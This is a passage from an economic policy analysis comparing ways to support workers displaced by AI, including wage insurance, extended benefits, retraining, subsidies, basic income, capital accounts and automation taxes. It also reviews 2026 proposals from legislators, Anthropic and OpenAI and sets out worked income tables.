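Six months of benefits cover little of an income loss that lasts 20 years, but paying the same benefits for 20 years could discourage people from taking new work. A 52-year-old who had earned $60,000 and received half of that in benefits would get $30,000 a year for as long as they stayed out of work. A new job at $45,000 would leave them only $15,000 a year better off, so they might reasonably turn it down. Support for a lasting loss has to continue as long as the loss does and still reward people for taking new work.

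Researchers disagree about how much long benefits discourage people from working. Dynan and colleagues cite research showing that unemployed workers search harder and accept lower pay as their benefits near an end. In a policy framework published in June, the AI company Anthropic (2026) cites studies which found that extended benefits did little to discourage job search in the Great Recession and the pandemic. Both findings could be true, since searching harder achieves less when jobs are scarce.

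### Why a believable promise raises spending early

A promise of support can raise spending before the government pays anything out. Under the permanent income formula, the 45-year-old earning $80,000 who saw a 20% chance of never earning again would cut spending by about $10,300 a year. If the government promised to replace half of any lost earnings until retirement, the cut would shrink to about $5,150. If the worker saw a 50% chance that a later government would repeal the promise before they needed it, the cut would be about $7,700, so the promise would raise spending by only half as much.

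Precautionary saving follows much the same pattern. In the two-period example, insurance reduces the household's saving from 13.2 to 10.7, but with a 50% chance of repeal, the household saves 12.0.

Real workers would probably respond less, because many don't plan that far ahead. Engen and Gruber found that more generous unemployment insurance reduced American households' savings only slightly. Workers also have reason to doubt such promises. Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), the US programme for people who lose their jobs to foreign trade, began in 1962, but its authorisation lapsed and nobody laid off after June 2022 can claim. Even if an automatic trigger starts support without a vote, legislators can still vote to end it.

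### Wage insurance

Wage insurance pays part of the gap between a worker's old wage and a lower new one. If it covers half the gap, a worker who moves from a $60,000 job to a $45,000 job receives an extra $7,500 a year. Unlike unemployment benefits, it starts only once the worker has a new job.

The best evidence on wage insurance comes from Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), a US program that offered it to workers aged 50 and over. It paid up to half the difference between a worker's old and new wages for up to two years, with a $10,000 limit in total, and excluded anyone whose new job paid more than $50,000. Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, compared people who lost their jobs just before and just after they turned 50. Disability benefits also become easier to get at 50, so the researchers subtracted the jump in outcomes at that age among workers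 whose employers' TAA applications had been refused.

Eligible workers were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the first two years, but the difference had disappeared after four years. Over those four years, they earned about $18,000 more, not counting the insurance payments, than workers just too young to qualify, who earned $68,630. They gained mainly by returning to work about three months sooner. Their new jobs paid no less, although the insurance gave them a reason to accept lower pay. Hyman and colleagues think this is because job offers get worse the longer people are out of work, so returning sooner made up for being less choosy.

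They also calculate that the programme paid for itself through higher tax receipts and lower spending on unemployment benefits. A general scheme would probably save less. TAA participants could draw unemployment benefits for up to three years while they trained, so each month of earlier work saved the government money. Where benefits stop after 26 weeks, the government saves nothing on benefits if someone finds a job in month nine instead of month twelve.

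Trials in Canada and Germany had weaker results, but both schemes were hard to use. The Canadian scheme required people to find full-time work within 26 weeks, and more than 40% of the eligible Americans who found new jobs took longer than that. German workers had to apply before they started a new job.

More seriously, the results might not hold on a large scale. Fewer than 0.3% of Americans filing new unemployment claims were eligible, so employers had no reason to take the insurance into account. Liberty Street Economics' *Wage Insurance* (2024) warns that if many applicants had it, employers might offer lower wages. People who search harder might also just take jobs that others would have found. The insurance worked about equally well in places with high and low unemployment, which is somewhat reassuring. But it doesn't help people who can't find a job at all, and two years of payments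 cover only a small part of a pay cut that lasts until retirement.

### Retraining with income support

TAA's main offer was training, with unemployment benefits that continued only while the worker trained. Between 2009 and 2022 it spent $9.2 billion on 341,311 people, or about $27,000 each. Dynan and colleagues cite a study by Hyman that found this support raised workers' wages and earnings over the next decade, although the effect on annual earnings had faded by the end. Hyman suspects it faded because technology kept changing which skills employers wanted.

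American retraining programmes have a mixed record. The most successful ones screen applicants, train them for industries where local employers are short of staff, and help with practical problems along the way. Dynan and colleagues cite research that found substantial and persistent earnings gains from such programmes. AI might make a newly learned skill obsolete within a few years. They suggest keeping courses short, so that people can get to a new job quickly and retrain again if necessary.

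Short retraining courses would waste less time and money than long ones if the skills they taught lost their value, but retraining doesn't create jobs. If AI reduced the total amount of work for people, retraining would mostly change who got the remaining jobs.

### Subsidising employment

Governments can also pay employers to keep people, or make it cheaper to employ them. Abolishing US payroll taxes would cut the cost of employing someone by roughly 15%, according to Dynan and colleagues. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, this kind of policy both supports workers' spending and holds down inflation. It can also stay in place for as long as the labour share stays low, and nobody has to give up support to work.

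Most of the money spent on a wage subsidy would go to jobs that would exist anyway. If a firm would employ 95 people at $50,000 a year without a subsidy and 100 with one, a 15% subsidy would cost $750,000 a year, or $150,000 for each of the five extra jobs. Restricting the subsidy to additional jobs would be cheaper, but firms could dismiss people and rehire them to qualify. At full employment, the subsidy would be an expensive way to create jobs. The cost is less of a concern in a slump, because workers and firms can spend the whole $750,000 they receive.

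The evidence on employment subsidies is thinner than the evidence on wage insurance. A Canadian programme for single parents on welfare paid half the gap between their earnings and a fixed benchmark if they found full-time work within a year. It had similar effects to American wage insurance and paid for itself, according to Hyman and colleagues. Subsidies paid to employers instead of workers had smaller and slower effects on average, and Germany's longer subsidy for short-time work raised pay more than it saved jobs. Neither result shows what a permanent subsidy would do when machines are getting cheaper every year.

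### Regular cash payments

A universal basic income would pay everyone the same amount, whether or not they worked. Payments would have no time limit, recipients wouldn't have to prove that AI caused their job loss, and graduates who had never been hired would also be covered. Because people would keep the income when they found work, they would have more reason to take a job than people on unemployment benefits.

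Recipients may still choose to work less because they can afford to. Dynan and colleagues report that studies of unconditional payments found modest to moderate reductions in work, while research on Alaska's annual dividend found no effect on total employment. Most of these payments were small or made long ago, so they are a poor guide to how people would respond to a payment large enough to live on. According to Moneywise, a new American pilot will send $1,000 a month for a year to 25 to 50 workers affected by AI. That is too few people and too short a time to show how people respond to lasting support. If AI left too few jobs for everyone who wanted one, it would matter less if some people chose not to work as much.

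Cost is the bigger obstacle. Paying every American $15,000 a year would cost more than $5 trillion, nearly as much as all federal spending apart from defence and interest. If 10 million people had lost their work to AI, only about 3 cents of each dollar would reach them. The government could recover much of the money by raising taxes on people who still have good incomes, so the net cost would be far lower. But those people would then face much higher tax rates, which legislators would have to approve.

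### A share in the capital

If income moves from wages to profits, people could receive part of the profits by owning shares, either through a national fund or in individual accounts. Unlike bank savings, shares insure workers against AI, because they should pay most when AI is replacing the most labour. Dynan and colleagues also expect ownership to be harder to reverse than a tax, which matters for a policy that has to last decades. A small majority in Congress can cut a benefit, but taking back assets that people already own would meet larger legal and political obstacles.

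Government-funded investment accounts could take decades to produce a substantial income. At a 4% payout, an income of $15,000 a year requires $375,000 in shares. If the government put $1,000 a year into a person's account and it grew by 5% a year, the account would take about 61 years to reach that amount. Anthropic proposes such accounts for all Americans but acknowledges that they would not cushion job losses in the near term. *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* (Cheng and Schaal, 2026) cites economists who expect broad ownership to take multiple decades.

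A government could speed this up by taking shares in AI companies as a one-off tax, or by borrowing to buy shares. Borrowing would pay off only if the shares earned more than the interest on the debt. People whose accounts held mostly AI shares would also lose money if the boom ended badly, perhaps just as they were losing their jobs for other reasons.

### Temporary taxes on automation

As in Beraja and Zorzi's model, taxing machines supports pay in the occupations they are taking over. If a machine can do a job for $100, a worker competing with it can't charge more than $100. A 10% tax on the machine raises that limit to $110.

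Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, calculated how large a tax on automating routine jobs in the United States should have been. They estimate that only 2.7% of the workers in these jobs moved to other work each year, so about half would still have been in them after 25 years. These workers' incomes fell by 12% between 1985 and 2000. The best tax would have been 7.5 to 10% until 1995 and then fallen gradually to about 1% by 2020. With it, these workers' lifetime welfare would have stayed the same or risen by up to 1%, instead of falling by 1 to 3%.

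The case for this tax is based on fairness. Unlike Beraja and Zorzi's argument, it doesn't require displaced workers to be unable to borrow, and unlike Falk and Tsoukalas's, it doesn't rely on lost sales. But it does depend on workers being slow to move. Lehr and Restrepo applied their method to Colombia's rapid opening to foreign trade in 1990 and found that the speed would have been justified only if about 20% of workers in exposed industries had moved each year, instead of 3%.

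They found no gain from slowing the technology itself. A modest tax reduces output only slightly, because firms give up only the machines that were barely worth buying, and the government keeps the revenue. Slower progress makes every machine worse and raises no money. Like Beraja and Zorzi, they accept that direct help would be better if the government could identify displaced workers. They also assume that everyone's wages will eventually be higher. If AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, a temporary tax would only postpone the loss.

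### What governments and companies have proposed

American proposals for AI job losses have mostly been small or exploratory. A December 2025 bill would have authorised up to $90 million in grants for the workers most affected by AI, according to Nextgov's *AI’s impact on US workforce receives renewed legislative scrutiny* (2025). At TAA's cost per person, that would help about 3,300 people. The European Union already has a fund for displaced workers, but its annual budget is only €35 million for 27 countries, according to Social Europe's *AI’s Impact on Europe’s Job Market*.

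Several proposals from 2026 would automatically provide more support as conditions got worse. Senator Brian Schatz drafted a bill with an unemployment trigger (Kumaresan, 2026). In August, three House Democrats introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), which would tax large AI companies to pay for public jobs in fields such as construction and child care. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) includes triggers (The Next Web, 2026) among ideas that the company calls "intentionally early and exploratory". *Resilient by Design* (Marinescu, 2025) combines insurance for displaced workers with a small payment to everyone.

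| Proposal | Trigger | What would follow |
|---|---|---|
| Schatz's draft bill | Unemployment above 5.5% for two quarters in a row | An automatic response across the whole government |
| AI Tax and Work Protection Act | Unemployment above 5%, counting people who have given up looking for work | A higher tax on AI and more money for public jobs |
| Anthropic | Unemployment of about 5% | Wage insurance, training grants, capital accounts |
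| Anthropic | Unemployment of about 10% | Longer unemployment benefits, and payments to people whose benefits have run out or who can't find a first job |
| Anthropic | Unemployment above its historical peaks | Lasting income support, perhaps including a basic income |
| OpenAI | Measures of AI displacement pass preset levels | Higher unemployment benefits and wage insurance, phased out as conditions settle |
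| Marinescu | Lasting, economy-wide shortage of jobs | A larger universal payment, funded by a tax on the digital sector |

Anthropic's plan for 10% unemployment would fill two of the gaps in existing benefits by covering people who have exhausted them and people who never qualified. The company is much vaguer about the most severe case. It lists taxes on AI use and capital gains as possible sources of money but says it isn't ready to advocate any of them. Both AI companies have an interest in how governments respond, since they sell the technology and would pay some of the taxes.

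Under the House bill, as summarized in PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, companies would pay 2% of the value of the tokens (units of text) that their models process or 3% of their AI sales, whichever is more. The rates would rise with unemployment. The sponsors want the tax both to save jobs and to fund new ones, according to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), but at 3% it would do little of either. If an employer replaced a $100,000 worker with $20,000 of AI services, the AI company would owe $600, so funding one $60,000 public job would take 100 such replacements. Higher rates would raise more money, as would taxing AI sales that replaced nobody. Lehr and Restrepo's tax starts high and falls on a schedule, whereas the bill's rates would also rise in an ordinary recession, penalizing AI companies for job losses they did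 not cause.

### Would the triggers work?

Unemployment is easy to measure and hard to manipulate, but it can fail to show a slow decline in work. Dynan and colleagues describe a lasting-displacement scenario in which about 10 million people gradually stop working. If unemployment rose steadily in that scenario, it would pass 5% after seven or eight years and 5.5% after 15, but never come near 10%. These triggers would still work better than the present rules for extended benefits, because they don't switch off when unemployment stops rising. Anthropic suggests also tracking wages, the labour share and the size of the labour force. The share of 25- to 54-year-olds with a job might be the best single addition, because it accounts for people who have stopped looking for work and isn't much affected by an ageing population.

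A trigger based on AI displacement itself would require somebody to decide which losses AI had caused. Investigators for Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), who approved about 61% of applications, could demand confidential company records but still needed considerable discretion to separate the effects of trade from those of automation. Trade leaves a record of imports and foreign factories, whereas AI may reduce employment through vacancies that firms never advertise, and firms' own explanations for layoffs are unreliable. Workers would have reason to blame AI if their support depended on it, and employers would have reason to deny AI's role if they would be taxed for it. Counting automated tasks wouldn't solve the problem because task automation isn't equivalent to job loss, as Palagashvili told a US Senate committee.

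Better data would help with national triggers, and Senators Jim Banks and John Hickenlooper want to add questions about AI to federal surveys, according to *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, 2026). But a survey can't establish why a particular worker lost their job.

Support doesn't have to depend on whether AI caused the job loss. Dynan and colleagues suggest limiting it to people who lost their jobs in mass layoffs, worked in shrinking occupations or took large pay cuts. Some people displaced by imports or bad management would also qualify, but their losses last just as long and reduce demand just as much. New graduates would need a separate way to qualify, since they haven't been laid off or taken a pay cut.

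### One worker, four kinds of support

The 52-year-old who earned $60,000 shows how the instruments differ. Ordinary benefits pay $15,000 over six months. The wage insurance follows the old TAA rules but is open to everyone over 50, and it gets the worker back to a lower-paid job three months sooner, as in the study. The extended benefits last a year and don't affect how quickly the worker finds a job. The table shows income over five years before tax, with public spending on this worker in brackets:

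| Support | Six months out of work, then $60,000 again | A year out of work, then $45,000 | No more work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary benefits only | $285,000 ($15,000) | $195,000 ($15,000) | $15,000 ($15,000) |
| With wage insurance | $285,000 ($15,000) | about $216,000 ($25,000) | $15,000 ($15,000) |
| With benefits for a year | $285,000 ($15,000) | $210,000 ($30,000) | $30,000 ($30,000) |
| With $15,000 a year for everyone | $360,000 ($90,000) | $270,000 ($90,000) | $90,000 ($90,000) |

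For a worker who takes a pay cut, wage insurance adds more income than extended benefits at a lower cost, because $11,250 of the gain is extra wages. At the tax rates Hyman and colleagues use, the government would recover about $3,000 of that. Wage insurance does nothing for a worker who never finds a job. The universal payment is the only one of the four policies that gives that worker a lasting income, but it pays just as much to someone who returns to full pay after six months. Counting everyone who receives it, the payment would cost more than $25 trillion over the five years, before any of it was recovered in tax. That is about $2.5 million per displaced worker if there were 10 million of them.

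The right choice therefore depends heavily on which kind of loss AI causes, and governments will have to start before they know. Instruments that pay only when a loss occurs are the safest to adopt early, because they cost little if it never does:

| Instrument | If losses are temporary | If they last for some workers | If they last for labour as a whole | Cost if the diagnosis is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
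| Longer unemployment benefits | Helps | Helps until they end | Helps only if they continue for years | Low, though some people may search less |
| Wage insurance | Rarely needed | Helps those who find work | Helps little, as jobs are scarce | Low |
| Retraining with income support | Rarely needed | Helps if employers want the skills | Helps little | Moderate: about $27,000 a person under TAA |
| Employment subsidies | Help in a slump | Help somewhat | Help while firms still need people | High at full employment |
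| Universal payments | Help, but mostly reach people with no loss | Same | Help most | Very high |
| Shared ownership of capital | Too slow | Too slow for most | Helps after decades | Moderate: people keep the assets, but their value may fall |
| Temporary automation tax | Helps little | Helps people who are slow to move | Only delays the loss | Moderate: some useful automation comes later |
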